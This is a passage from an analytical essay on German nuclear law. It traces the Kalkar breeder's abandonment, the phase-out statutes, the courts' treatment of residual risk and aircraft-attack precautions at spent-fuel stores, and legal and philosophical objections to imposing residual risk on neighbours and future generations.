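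The reactor still did not start after the court victory. Töpfer had told the state how to treat certain questions but had not ordered it to issue the licence. The state ministry kept commissioning reports on matters that earlier licences had settled, and it brought in new experts who needed months to learn the subject. Horst Sendler, a former president of the Federal Administrative Court, called this "exit-oriented" enforcement, meaning that a law is applied in order to stop it from working. The weekly *Die Zeit* coined the verb *kalkarisieren* for it.

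Keeping the sodium hot and the staff in place cost 105 million marks a year from 1988. The research ministry, three electricity companies and the manufacturer Siemens shared the bill, and none of them could foresee when the wait would end. On 20 March 1991 they agreed to stop paying, which ended the project before the reactor had held any fuel. Construction, estimated at 6.5 billion marks, and the wait cost nearly 7 billion marks in total.

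The Münster judges had feared that the first breeder would force Germany to build more. Germany instead gave up the technology after paying for almost the entire prototype, which is good evidence that the Constitutional Court was right not to treat the first step as irreversible. But the court's own expectations were also wrong, because the prototype never produced the operating experience that was supposed to inform parliament, and the decision on commercial breeders that the court expected in the 1990s never came before the Bundestag.

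### Leaving nuclear power

The reversal of the fundamental decision of 1959 began in 1998, when the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a federal government after an election and agreed to end nuclear power. They negotiated first with the companies that owned the reactors. The agreement of June 2000, printed as Blätter's *Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen vom 14. Juni 2000* (2000), states that the two sides still disagreed about nuclear energy but the companies respected the government's decision to stop using it for electricity.

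Parliament turned the agreement into a statute in 2002. The law ruled out licences for further nuclear power stations and gave each existing reactor an amount of electricity it could still produce, equal to about 32 years of operation in total. Companies could transfer these amounts between plants, usually from older to newer ones. The law therefore set no final date, as the Constitutional Court's *Pressemeldung BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* later explained. It required safety reviews, but Winter points out that, because of the expense, it did not make operators bring old reactors up to the latest state of science and technology. The government thus accepted older safety standards for the remaining years of nuclear power, even though it considered the technology too dangerous to keep.

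A government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats changed course again in 2010. It called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy and gave the reactors additional electricity quotas, enough for about 8 more years of operation for those built up to 1980 and 14 for newer ones. In return, the companies had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel. The statute kept the ban on new plants.

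Three months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused core melts at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The German government took the oldest reactors off the grid within days. According to Winter, the government officially argued that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent major accidents, Germany had to question nuclear power fundamentally. That summer, parliament passed the Thirteenth Act amending the Atomic Energy Act. The act withdrew the 2010 quotas, closed eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine, up to the end of 2022.

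The nuclear industry replied that a German plant would have survived the conditions at Fukushima. Winter thinks this misses the point, because the government now considered the worst accident so monstrous that a country had to rule it out with certainty, which nobody can do. That requirement is close to the demand for absolute safety that the Court had rejected in 1978 in favour of the threshold of practical reason. It doesn't contradict the ruling, however, because the Court had allowed parliament to permit reactors without demanding certainty but had not obliged it to keep permitting them.

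Fukushima revealed little about the risk at a German plant on the Neckar that no tsunami can reach. It did add modestly to knowledge by giving a reason to trust risk calculations less, since Japanese engineers and regulators had also believed that they had excluded such an accident. But what changed in 2011 was mostly that politicians became less willing to bear a risk whose size they had roughly known for decades.

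### What the 2016 judgment allowed

Three energy groups challenged the 2011 act, and the Constitutional Court ruled on 6 December 2016. According to the headnotes in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren*, the legislature could treat the Fukushima accident as a reason to speed up the nuclear exit to protect public health and the environment, even without new findings about the danger. It could also take back the additional quotas of 2010, because the companies had only a limited basis for relying on them.

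The 2002 quotas were different, because the state had promised them in exchange for the phase-out. Because of the fixed closing dates, two of the complainants could not use large parts of these quotas in their own groups' reactors. The Court held that this restricted their property unreasonably. It also held, in a headnote, that Article 14 can protect companies that invest in their plants in justified reliance on existing law. This helped operators who had invested between the 2010 extension and its reversal.

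The judges let parliament choose between longer running times, transferable quotas and financial compensation. After another court case, the government agreed in March 2021 to pay four companies a total of about 2.4 billion euros.

The judgment makes the earlier duty look less important for a parliament that wants to reduce a risk. Such a parliament doesn't have to show that anything unforeseen has happened. It may judge the same risk more severely than its predecessors, provided it pays for the particular expectations the law has created. This freedom is sensible, because no measurement can prove how much risk a society ought to accept. But the Court recognised that companies will invest less in a technology, including in its safety, if each new majority can change the terms without paying.

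### The end of generation and the talk of a return

The last three reactors were due to close on 31 December 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, the coalition parties quarrelled over keeping them open. Chancellor Olaf Scholz used his power under Article 65 to settle the government's position that all three would run until 15 April 2023. He could not make that change himself, because the closing date was set by statute. The Bundestag amended the Act in November 2022, and nuclear generation in Germany ended on the new date.

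A later committee of inquiry examined how the government had reached these decisions and published its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2025), in February 2025. In a separate opinion, *2 UA Votum Bündnis 90 Die Grünen*, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen asked whether a longer extension would have been unconstitutional. They argued that the constitution requires the best possible precaution according to the latest state of science and technology, and that the old plants did not meet this standard. Their argument has some force for an extension of many years. It is less convincing for a short one, because the same plants were lawful on 15 April and would have had to become unconstitutional soon afterwards. The party also had a political interest in the answer.

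In the election campaign of early 2025, the Christian Democrats promised to examine whether the last reactors could restart. Their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats that spring did not include a return to nuclear fission and supported research on fusion instead. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake. To build new reactors, his government would first need a parliamentary majority to repeal the 2002 ban. The rule that only the legislature may make the fundamental decision on nuclear power, which once protected its introduction, therefore now protects the phase-out.

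### Did the duty ever force a decision?

No court has relied on the duty to revisit earlier decisions to order the German parliament to reconsider nuclear power. Major changes in nuclear policy followed elections, coalition bargains and an accident abroad, and in 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives although no discovery had made them safer. In 2021 the Court ordered parliament to amend the Climate Protection Act, but mainly to protect people's freedom in later decades, not because lawmakers had failed to reconsider an old decision.

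A defender of the duty could say that it works without lawsuits, because companies know from it that a licensing law can change, and the opposition can use it as a constitutional argument for reopening a question. In 1978 Laufs evidently felt he had to deny that there were new findings. These effects are real but small, and politicians would probably have had the same arguments if the Court had never stated the duty.

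The duty could matter more if a parliamentary majority refused to consider plain evidence, for instance after a core melt in one German reactor while others of the same type were still running in the country. A court might then find that the basis of the old decision no longer held. Germany never faced that case, so nobody knows how obvious the evidence would have to be.

The resolution of December 1978 had a more definite effect than the constitutional duty, although it was only a political expectation. It tied the next decision to the reactor's start-up, and the commissions supplied the evidence. The Bundestag voted again four years later. Under the duty alone, the politicians who had approved the reactor would have had to notice for themselves that it was time to reconsider.

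## Where have courts drawn the line between required precaution and residual risk?

Parliament never put a number on residual risk, so officials had to apply the threshold of practical reason plant by plant, and neighbours who disagreed went to the administrative courts. Whether a risk counts as residual matters a great deal to neighbours, because they can insist on required precautions but must put up with residual risk. The Kalkar judges had left open how closely courts should check the officials' conclusions. The Federal Administrative Court gave its general answer in 1985, in a case about a reactor that was never built.

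### The pressure vessel at Wyhl

In the 1970s a utility planned a pressurised water reactor at Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine. Opponents occupied the building site in February 1975, and neighbours and nearby municipalities sued to have the first partial licence annulled. Their most successful argument concerned the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. If the vessel burst suddenly, its fragments could break open the containment, and the safety systems could not prevent a large release of radioactivity. The licensing authority thought good steel and regular inspections were enough, so it didn't require a concrete shell around the vessel.

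The administrative court in Freiburg annulled the licence on 14 March 1977 because there was no shell to contain a burst. The judges accepted that a burst was very unlikely but thought the consequences would be too severe to tolerate any remaining probability. That same spring, the administrative court in Würzburg considered the same hazard at another plant, Grafenrheinfeld, and did not require a shell.

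The Freiburg court's reasoning is flawed regardless of how likely a burst was, because the concrete shell it demanded did not meet the court's own test. The shell could also fail, so it would have made a disaster less likely but still possible.

The appeal court in Mannheim reversed the decision on 30 March 1982. By then the Kalkar ruling had replaced absolute safety with practical reason as the standard, and the Mannheim judges considered a burst practically excluded even without a shell. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) upheld the licence on 19 December 1985 (BVerwGE 72, 300).

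The federal judges concluded from the structure of section 7 that the executive alone is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, and therefore also for deciding which risks people must accept. Under this principle, which German lawyers call the *Funktionsvorbehalt*, a court may not replace the executive's assessment with its own when scientists disagree.

The same judges interpreted required precaution very broadly. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil* (2008), a later judgment on nuclear waste, restates their view that precaution goes beyond averting danger as police law defines it. Precaution also covers cases where danger is only suspected because science can neither confirm nor rule out a causal link. Officials must also consider purely theoretical calculations and make cautious assumptions where knowledge is missing.

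After the Wyhl judgment, neighbours could sue over suspected dangers as well as known ones, but they could not demand more than the required precaution. The Federal Administrative Court had already held in 1980, in a case about the Stade power station, that neighbours cannot demand that radiation be kept below the legal limits. The Wyhl judgment strengthened the standard but made it harder for neighbours to enforce, because the authority they were suing largely decided what the standard required.

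### Mülheim-Kärlich and the licensing procedure

If judges seldom review the result of a risk assessment, the procedure officials follow matters more. The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this in December 1979, in a case about the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor near Koblenz (BVerfGE 53, 30). The builders had moved the reactor building by about 70 metres because of a geological fault. The authority let them proceed with the new plans without involving the public again, and a higher court allowed construction to continue while a neighbour's lawsuit was pending. The neighbour complained that this violated the right to life and physical integrity.

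The majority rejected the complaint but accepted the principle behind it. By licensing a reactor, the state shares responsibility for the danger, and it fulfils its duty to protect partly through the licensing procedure. An authority that disregards procedural rules made for this purpose can therefore violate a fundamental right. Not every procedural mistake does so, but a neighbour no longer has to show that the reactor itself is unsafe.

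Justices Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner dissented. They agreed with the majority on the principle but wanted the Court to apply it to this case. They thought the higher court had underestimated how much the rules on public participation protect neighbours and should have examined whether the authority had broken those rules. Their argument was good because the Atomic Energy Act leaves the level of safety open, so neighbours can most easily influence it through the procedure.

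The reactor started regular operation in 1987 and ran for about a year. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first partial licence because the authority had based it on plans that the builders no longer meant to follow. The authority issued a new one, but the courts annulled that too, with the final ruling in January 1998, because officials had not properly investigated the earthquake risk.

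The 1998 judgment also bars courts from closing such a gap with their own investigation. They must annul the licence if the gap affects the plaintiff's legally protected interests, even if a complete investigation might have led to the same decision. Otherwise they would have to guess how the authority would have reacted, and would become responsible for part of the risk assessment. The authority can prevent the annulment by completing the investigation while the case is still running.

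### Aircraft attacks after September 2001

For a long time, German authorities saw aircraft mainly as a source of accidents. They considered a crash on a nuclear plant so improbable that they did not count protection against it as required precaution. Because they had discretion to refuse a licence, they could still ask for this protection, but neighbours could not.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed this. On 18 October a committee of the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) heard experts on deliberate aircraft crashes, and a working group began studying the subject in November. The question was urgent because the authorities were about to license new stores for spent fuel. Under a 2002 amendment, operators had to keep this fuel at their power stations until a final repository was ready.

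One of these stores is at Brunsbüttel on the lower Elbe. In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed it to hold up to 80 Castor casks, which are heavy metal containers, in a concrete hall for 40 years. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the hall or fire anti-tank weapons at the casks.

The Office had not treated a deliberate crash as residual risk. It followed the interior ministry's view that such an attack was improbable but could not be ruled out. The experts it consulted expected the hall to stay standing. Some wreckage and burning fuel might get inside, but the radiation would remain below the evacuation threshold.

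The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed the suit in January 2007 without examining these findings. It reasoned that terrorists attack the state and the public as a whole, so precautions against them protect the public, and that an individual neighbour benefits only incidentally and therefore cannot sue.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht overturned this on 10 April 2008. Radiation endangers a neighbour in the same way whether it escapes through a technical fault or because of an attack, and the court had held in 1989 that the Act requires the same level of protection in both cases. The number of other people at risk doesn't weaken one person's claim. The judges found no support in the Act for the argument, made by Fritz Ossenbühl and other lawyers, that a terrorist attack resembles an act of war and falls outside the licensing rules. They thought the Act's wording was broad enough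 to cover new kinds of threat, and cited the Kalkar ruling on the dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

The court's own case law was a greater obstacle, because in 1997 another of its divisions had ruled that residual risk starts directly beyond the design-basis accidents. Measures against anything worse would then only reduce the residual risk, and neighbours could not insist on them. The judges in 2008 disagreed, finding it absurd to require precautions against a mere suspicion but not against an accident that engineers clearly recognise. By then licensing practice included a fourth level of safety for accidents beyond the design basis, with a separate category for very rare events such as aircraft crashes. Measures against such accidents and events are required precaution if the state of science and technology calls for them.

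The judges added that residual risk is risk that nobody can reduce any further. Taken literally, this definition would leave hardly any residual risk, because more concrete or more guards can reduce almost any risk a little. It is workable only because the same judgment lets the authority decide how much protection is enough.

The executive had already moved aircraft attacks out of residual risk in the licence, although the ruling is often credited with doing so. The judges confirmed the new boundary and allowed neighbours to rely on it. A neighbour may now challenge a licence by describing a sufficiently likely attack that the existing protection would not stop and that could endanger life or health. The judges sent the case back to the court in Schleswig to determine whether the store was adequately protected.

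### The aircraft that the Office left out

Before the Schleswig court decided again, two dairy farmers brought a similar case about the store at the Unterweser power station. When the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed the store in September 2003, it had considered crashes of airliners up to the Boeing 747 but not the Airbus A380, which was still under development.

The Office reasoned that a deliberate crash was very unlikely, and one with an A380 even more so, because there would be few of these aircraft and pilots would need special training. It also said that reliable design data did not yet exist, and that its results for smaller aircraft suggested the doses would stay well below the limits. The higher administrative court in Lüneburg accepted these reasons.

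The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), its judgment of 22 March 2012, rejects nearly all of these arguments. The Office had decided that deliberate crashes required precaution although they were improbable, so the judges found it circular to use the same improbability to justify taking less precaution. The need for a specially trained pilot did not set the aircraft apart, because every airliner needs one. On the lower court's findings, the statement about doses was only a supposition. A licence for 40 years also has to take account of an aircraft that will foreseeably enter service in that time. Only a real lack of design data could have excused leaving the aircraft out, and the lower court had not checked whether the data existed.

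The federal judges also corrected the lower court's treatment of the evidence. The Office had relied on tests from 1992, in which experts fired an anti-tank weapon at a cask. The farmers argued that modern weapons would do more damage inside it, and the lower court held that they had failed to prove this. But the authority bears the burden of proof. Neighbours only need to show that its assumptions appear refutable, and then the court must take evidence.

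Drawing this line is difficult when the important documents are secret. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that a court can't expect people to give details about files they have never seen. It also can't declare the files irrelevant and accept whatever the authority says as plausible. A special panel of judges has to decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the files stay closed, the trial court must use every other source it has, and remaining doubts can count against the authority.

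In its *Urteil* (2013), the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht applied these rules to Brunsbüttel and found that enough data on the A380 had been published before November 2003. Lufthansa had ordered 15 of the aircraft in December 2001, and popular magazines had described their weight, dimensions and fuel tanks. The Office could have made a rough estimate and asked the manufacturer for anything else it needed, which its experts first did in 2005.

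A later expert report from 2010 concluded that an A380 crash would expose the nearest residents to only 0.0014 millisieverts; the threshold for evacuation is 100. The court received a short note on the result but not even a redacted copy of the report. The experts had transferred results from the smaller A340 and from two other storage facilities rather than simulating an A380 crash. To be safe, they had assumed that the building would collapse. The judges had considerable doubts about this method. The A380 is about 60 per cent heavier than the A340, and the Office itself roughly estimated at the hearing that this made the effects of a crash 560 times as great.

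The court did not decide whether the report had closed the gap. It had found further gaps in how the Office had investigated and assessed the risks, and it annulled the licence on 19 June 2013. The judgment became final in January 2015. The court made no finding that an attack would release dangerous amounts of radioactivity.

The neighbour won, but the nine casks of fuel already in the hall stayed there, with nowhere obvious to take them. According to the environmental association BUND, the store has operated since the judgment only under an official order.

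### A boundary that depends on the building

The classification of aircraft attacks can also differ within one site. A recognised environmental association challenged the licence for dismantling Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that had shut down in 2011, arguing that the licence provided too little protection against a deliberate crash. The state authority had classified a crash on new storage areas for low- and medium-level waste as a residual risk.

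The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* upheld that decision. These areas could do much less damage than spent fuel, and the judges considered it inconceivable that terrorists would choose them over the reactor building next to them. But they found that the lower court was wrong to treat a crash on the closed reactor itself as residual risk too, because the building still held fuel when the authority granted the licence and still had symbolic value. The error did not help the association, since the old operating licence still covered the building.

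The two findings are consistent with the rule that a graver possible harm calls for more precaution. They also show that federal judges don't leave every classification to others. The judges readily correct reasoning that excludes a whole kind of hazard from required precaution, as they did in 2008, but they are much more cautious about saying how thick a wall must be.

### Parliament writes the prerogative into the Act

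For more than 30 years, the executive's prerogative rested on the courts' reading of the Act. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held, in a case outside nuclear law, that neither officials nor judges may limit judicial review without a sufficiently clear basis in statute, but it left open whether there could be exceptions. The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht noticed that this might affect nuclear law, but did not have to resolve the question because the 2008 federal judgment bound it.

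The government presented its *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, a bill on protection against sabotage and terrorism, as a more precise statement of what the courts already recognised. BUND pointed out that the new section 44 expressly laid down the executive's prerogative for the first time, and suspected that the bill was a response to the Brunsbüttel judgment.

Opponents thought it would make lawsuits pointless. In May, umweltFAIRaendern (2021), a blog critical of nuclear power, argued that a plant or a waste transport would count as safe simply because the authority thought so. Courts would have no access to the security documents, and residents would have to trust that officials were always right.

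The Bundestag passed the *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021) on 10 June, after the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD had supported the bill in its environment committee. The Bundesrat's environment committee wanted to add a section 44a on the duty to produce files and give information, and recommended sending the law to the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers. The Bundesrat decided against this on 25 June.

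The critics were right about secrecy, the main practical obstacle in the Brunsbüttel case, which the rejected section would have addressed. But they probably exaggerated the effect on the right to sue. In 2012, the judges based their minimum requirements on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees effective legal protection against the state. Parliament can't remove that guarantee by amending the Atomic Energy Act, so courts must still check whether an authority investigated thoroughly and made cautious assumptions.

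The amendment also fits the essentiality doctrine better than the earlier situation did, because the elected legislature has now decided how far citizens can challenge in court a decision about their lives, which is surely an essential question.

### Should judges decide whether an assessment is right?

Since the Wyhl judgment, German courts have asked whether the authority had enough data, followed the state of science and technology, and avoided arbitrary conclusions. If it did, its assessment stands, even if the judges would have been more careful.

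The most familiar reason for this restraint is that judges lack technical expertise. Marburger observed in 1981 that a police officer can usually judge a danger from ordinary experience, but that probability estimates in technical safety law have to rest on expert opinion. A judge who overrules the authority is therefore mostly choosing one expert over another. When courts each made that choice for themselves in 1977, they issued contradictory rulings on bursting pressure vessels.

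Expertise is only part of the argument for leaving risk assessment to officials, because they depend on experts too. In the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's view, only politicians can ultimately answer for the content of a risk assessment. A minister who accepts too much risk can lose office, and parliament can change the law, but voters can't remove a judge. Officials can also tighten a licence when knowledge improves, while courts generally judge a licence by the situation on the day the authority granted it.

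The argument from politics is convincing on how much risk to accept, but weaker on factual questions, such as how much fuel would run into a hall after a crash. An election can't correct a mistake in that calculation, particularly if the calculation is secret.

Restraint also gives the authority some power over who may sue it. In the second Brunsbüttel case, the operator claimed that the hazard of a deliberate crash was residual risk. It said the Office had examined the hazard voluntarily, to make new stores more acceptable to the public. The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht rejected this because the Office had written otherwise in the 2003 licence. The neighbour would have had a much harder case if the Office had worded the licence differently.

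Reviewing an authority's investigation gives courts more control than it might seem. Courts overturned the licences for Mülheim-Kärlich and Brunsbüttel on this basis, and the review exposed an omission that the authority could have avoided by reading a few magazine articles. New weapons will test this approach again. A report for the campaign group .ausgestrahlt lists drones carrying explosives as a possible way to attack a nuclear storage site. An authority that ignores them will probably lose in court, but one that studies them carefully may well win even if its conclusion is wrong.

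## Is it justified to impose the residual risk on everyone?

After 1978, German courts argued about which risks are residual but seldom revisited why a neighbour who never agreed to a reactor must live with them. The Constitutional Court had reasoned briefly that nobody can escape uncertainty beyond the threshold of practical reason, so all citizens must bear it as a "socially adequate" burden. In the 1980s, several German lawyers and the sociologist Ulrich Beck attacked this answer. Some of their arguments, if sound, invalidate the threshold itself, while others show only that officials or parliament misused it.

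### The licence as a duty to tolerate

A householder can normally ask a civil court to stop a neighbour's dangerous activity. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, the householder can't have a civil court shut a reactor once its operator has a final licence. The householder can still demand protective measures, or money if such measures are impracticable.

Murswiek argues in *Die staatliche Verantwortung für die Risiken der Technik* (1985) that a permission to impair other people's rights is also an order to those people to tolerate the impairment. Although a private company runs the reactor, the state restricts the neighbours' rights by stopping them from defending themselves.

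Under the Basic Law, the state must justify such a restriction. Parliament must authorise it in a statute that names the right concerned. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate purpose, no milder means would achieve that purpose, and it doesn't burden people more than the purpose justifies. Calling the risk "socially adequate" doesn't show that any of these requirements are met. According to Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, the term merely states the result of a value judgement that somebody has already made. It can't replace an explanation of how residual risk fits within the limits on rights that the Basic Law allows.

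The objection could have serious legal consequences, because section 7 does not name any basic right that it restricts. The Court had argued from this omission that parliament had not authorised anyone to harm the neighbours. If a duty to tolerate risk in itself restricts the right to life, the same omission would make section 7 unconstitutional.

A defender can reply that the right to life protects people from harm and serious danger, but not from every chance of harm. Every driving licence and gas connection exposes somebody else to a small risk. If each of these restricted the right to life, parliament would have to name that right in most of its statutes, and doing so would soon become meaningless. Murswiek accepts much of this. He treats freedom from danger as the minimum that everyone can claim and risks below that level as socially adequate, and he considers a general duty to bear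 those risks necessary.

Some lawyers argued that the Basic Law itself justifies imposing the risk, because since 1959 it has given the federation the power to legislate on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. This argument is weak because the power to legislate on a subject includes the power to forbid it.

The comparison with driving and gas supports the threshold, but it doesn't justify calling the residual risk "socially adequate". That label implies that the risk is acceptable by nature, so nobody has to ask what the neighbours or the country get in exchange for it. If the risk does need a justification, somebody must ask whether the country needs the reactor, as the farmer at Hönnepel had done. The Constitutional Court left that question to parliament, which is defensible, since judges can't forecast electricity demand better than anyone else. But then the neighbours must bear the risk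 because parliament decided that the reactor was worth it, not because of anything special about the risk.

### Whether society had accepted the risk

Criminal law treats railways as socially adequate because people have lived with them for generations and regard them as normal. Fast breeders were neither familiar nor regarded as normal in 1978, a year after tens of thousands of people had demonstrated at Kalkar. Acceptance of ordinary reactors did not grow with time either. Lawrence notes that the Social Democrats, then the country's second-largest party, turned away from nuclear energy at their congress in August 1986, and that critics increasingly wanted to test whether the technology was compatible with the aims of society.

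The best reply is that social adequacy is a legal judgement about what people can reasonably expect of one another, not a finding about public opinion. Otherwise a protest movement could abolish a legal duty by growing large enough, and a deadly but popular practice would become lawful. This fits the Constitutional Court's refusal to count political controversy when applying the essentiality doctrine, which determines what parliament must decide itself. A legal opinion published by the Bavarian environment ministry (StMUV) interprets the Kalkar ruling as not requiring public acceptance. On this reading, the legislature is in principle free to weigh the arguments and decide for or against nuclear power, but if it decides in favour, it must protect life and health.

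This answers the objection, but again it makes the phrase "socially adequate" superfluous, because the vote in parliament alone justifies imposing the risk. The phrase is also misleading, because it presents a changeable political judgement as a fact about society. On 27 September 2001 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told the Bundestag that after the attacks of that month nobody could ever again call a plane crash on a nuclear power station a residual risk. The lawyer Ulrich Wollenteit quotes the remark in a submission on nuclear terrorism. The reactors were no weaker than before the attacks, but officials had changed their minds about what people might do to them. Trittin overstated this, since Bavarian officials later classified a deliberate crash on waste stores at the Isar 1 reactor as a residual risk, and the courts agreed.

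### Small risks and their total

West Germany produced about 9 per cent of its electricity from uranium in 1975. According to Lawrence, the share was 36 per cent by the end of 1985, from 19 power stations. No official had decided that 19 was an acceptable number, because authorities and courts judged each plant on its own.

The growth of the total follows from a short formula. Let p be the chance that one reactor has a severe accident in a given year. The chance that it gets through the year without one is 1 − p. If N reactors each run for T years, they must get through N·T reactor-years, and if accidents are independent of one another, the chance that all of them do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N·T times. The chance of at least one severe accident is therefore

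1 − (1 − p)^(N·T)

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, which lies between the German Risk Study's two estimates for a core melt. With 20 reactors and 40 years, N·T is 800, and the formula gives 1 − 0.99999^800, or about 0.8 per cent.

| Reactors, each running for 40 years | Reactor-years | Chance of at least one severe accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 120, the farmer's forecast for breeders | 4,800 | 4.7% |

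The first row is roughly the risk to a household near one reactor and far from all the others. That household's risk hardly changes when a company builds another reactor 400 kilometres away, so it has no grounds to sue, although the risk to the country has grown. Lawsuits based on individual rights therefore can't control the total risk. Murswiek saw this problem and argued that the constitutional principle of equality obliges the state to consider the collective risk as well. Lawrence cites a lawyer named Ernst, who demanded in 1978 that the legislature set the total number of permitted installations.

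Defenders can answer that benefits add up too. Twenty reactors produce twenty times as much electricity as one, so if the risk of one is worth its output, the risk of twenty may be worth theirs. This is a good answer as long as the country needs the twentieth reactor as much as the first. Defenders can also say that no licence obliges parliament to permit more reactors, so it can stop the growth at any time. But Lawrence argues that the more money a country has invested in a long-term plan, the less likely it is to change course, and Kalkar is a fair example of this.

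The objection shows that officials had applied the threshold of practical reason to the wrong quantity, or at least to only one of the two that matter, but it doesn't refute the threshold itself. Parliament could correct this by setting a limit for the whole programme and dividing it among the plants. If it accepted 0.8 per cent in total and the country built 120 breeders, each would have to be six times as safe as in the example, with a chance of 1 in 600,000 a year. Lawrence thought it impossible to fix residual risk by statute, and looked for limits in the wording and identity of the constitution instead. But parliament can limit the total risk without setting a figure for it. By banning new plants and setting electricity quotas, the phase-out law of 2002 in effect limited both the number of plants (N) and their years of operation (T).

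### People who cannot vote yet

People alive in 1978 could hope to change the law at the next election, but people born in the year 3000 will inherit the waste without having had any such influence. Largely because of this waste, the constitutional lawyer Hasso Hofmann concluded in 1981 that nuclear energy was ethically irresponsible and unconstitutional (Streffer 2011, *Legal questions of managing high level radioactive waste*). People would have to keep the waste under strict control for longer than anyone can plan, and no one can predict what needs, values, technical abilities or governments those people will have.

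In the lectures by Benda and colleagues, the legal core of the argument is Hofmann's view that the state may not expose later generations, however distant, to greater dangers than it may lawfully impose on the living. Ernst Benda thought nuclear energy might differ from other technical risks on this point, but he committed himself only to the view that lawyers can't wholly neglect the residual risk to future generations.

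According to Geulen's *Einschränkung des Rechtsschutzes gegen Atomanlagen*, the nuclear industry was planning in 1978 to build a reprocessing plant and an underground repository at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony, for the spent fuel of 40 power stations. Each station would produce 30 to 35 tonnes a year, so the centre would receive up to 1,400 tonnes annually. About a thousandth of the plutonium-239 is left after ten half-lives, or some 8,000 human generations. Iodine-129 has a half-life of 15.7 million years, but because it decays so slowly, it gives off much less radiation than the same amount of plutonium-239.

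The formula for combining the risk from many reactors also works for combining the risk over many years. If a repository has a 1 in a million chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within 100,000 years is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent.

Hofmann's opponents replied, in Streffer's summary, that the waste was technically and socially manageable. In a deep repository the surrounding rock contains the waste, so safety doesn't depend on later societies being stable or competent. A leak would probably be slow and local, and the waste becomes less dangerous over time. A country that burns coal to avoid using reactors also leaves long-lived waste, since part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. Every generation makes decisions for its successors without asking them, and it leaves them wealth and knowledge as well as waste.

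These replies are convincing about how bad the harm is likely to be, but they don't solve the problem of who decides. The Kalkar rules depend on somebody being able to correct a mistake. Officials can tighten the licence when science advances, and voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk. Once a repository is sealed, correction becomes very difficult, and those who made the mistake will be dead by the time it causes harm in the distant future. There is also little experience on which to base a judgement of practical reason, because no engineer has ever kept anything safe for 100,000 years. Hofmann's argument therefore does challenge the threshold itself, at least for harm in the distant future. It removes the usual reasons for trusting the judgement that harm is practically excluded, though it doesn't prove that nuclear waste is too dangerous.

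German courts have already heard this dispute over Konrad, a former iron-ore mine that the authorities chose as a repository for low- and medium-level waste. Opponents claimed that the proof of long-term safety did not meet the state of science and technology. According to a paper for a Bundestag commission on waste storage, the answer was that experts had considered all conceivable and realistically possible developments. That answer depends heavily on the word "realistically", which amounts to the standard of practical reason.

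Germany still has no repository for high-level waste. SRzG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, expects the search to last decades and possibly until the end of the century. It points out that the conflict is also between older and younger people alive today. Someone who turned 18 in 2026 never voted on nuclear power while a German reactor was running, but will pay taxes in a state responsible for the waste. The operators provided some compensation in 2017 by paying about 24 billion euros into a public fund for storing it, but later taxpayers will have to cover any shortfall.

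### Guarding the plutonium

The Constitutional Court answered the Münster judges' fear of a surveillance state by saying that section 7 doesn't authorise totalitarian surveillance. Alexander Roßnagel, a law professor, later developed that fear in a 1984 book titled, in translation, "Radioactive Decay of Fundamental Rights?"

Murswiek called this answer dangerously naive, if the Court meant that people are safe from such surveillance because no statute allows it. Once the plutonium exists, the state must protect the population from its misuse. If ordinary policing isn't enough, the government must either break its duty to protect life or restrict freedom, and it will restrict freedom. Parliament will then pass whatever authorisation is missing. A state that creates great dangers can later justify great restrictions as necessary, so a responsible legislature has to consider those restrictions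 while it still has a choice.

This argument is strong whether or not plutonium is as dangerous as the Münster judges believed, a question Murswiek left open. The threshold of practical reason is badly suited to such a case because it limits how likely an accident can be, whereas the harm here comes from the precautions, and stricter precautions increase that harm.

Murswiek also gave the best reply, which is that a legislature need not avoid every risk of an unwelcome constitutional side effect, however small, because it can often avert one risk only by accepting another. It has to compare the advantages of the breeder reactor with the risk to freedom and decide whether that risk is small enough to accept. The Constitutional Court left this comparison to parliament, whose commission of inquiry later took it up.

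Experience hasn't settled whether the critics were right to fear a police state. West Germany did not become one while its reactors were running, but it also never built the fleet of breeder reactors that the critics were worried about. A milder version of the problem appeared in the Brunsbüttel case, where secrecy about possible attacks weakened a citizen's position in court, although no surveillance was involved.

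### Who answers for a catastrophe

Ulrich Beck argued that safety law produces "organised irresponsibility", because it divides responsibility for a hazard among so many engineers, officials, committees and judges that everyone can follow the rules and nobody is to blame for the result. In his view, limits and licences turn the possibility of a catastrophe into a routine administrative matter, and the term "residual risk" makes it sound normal.

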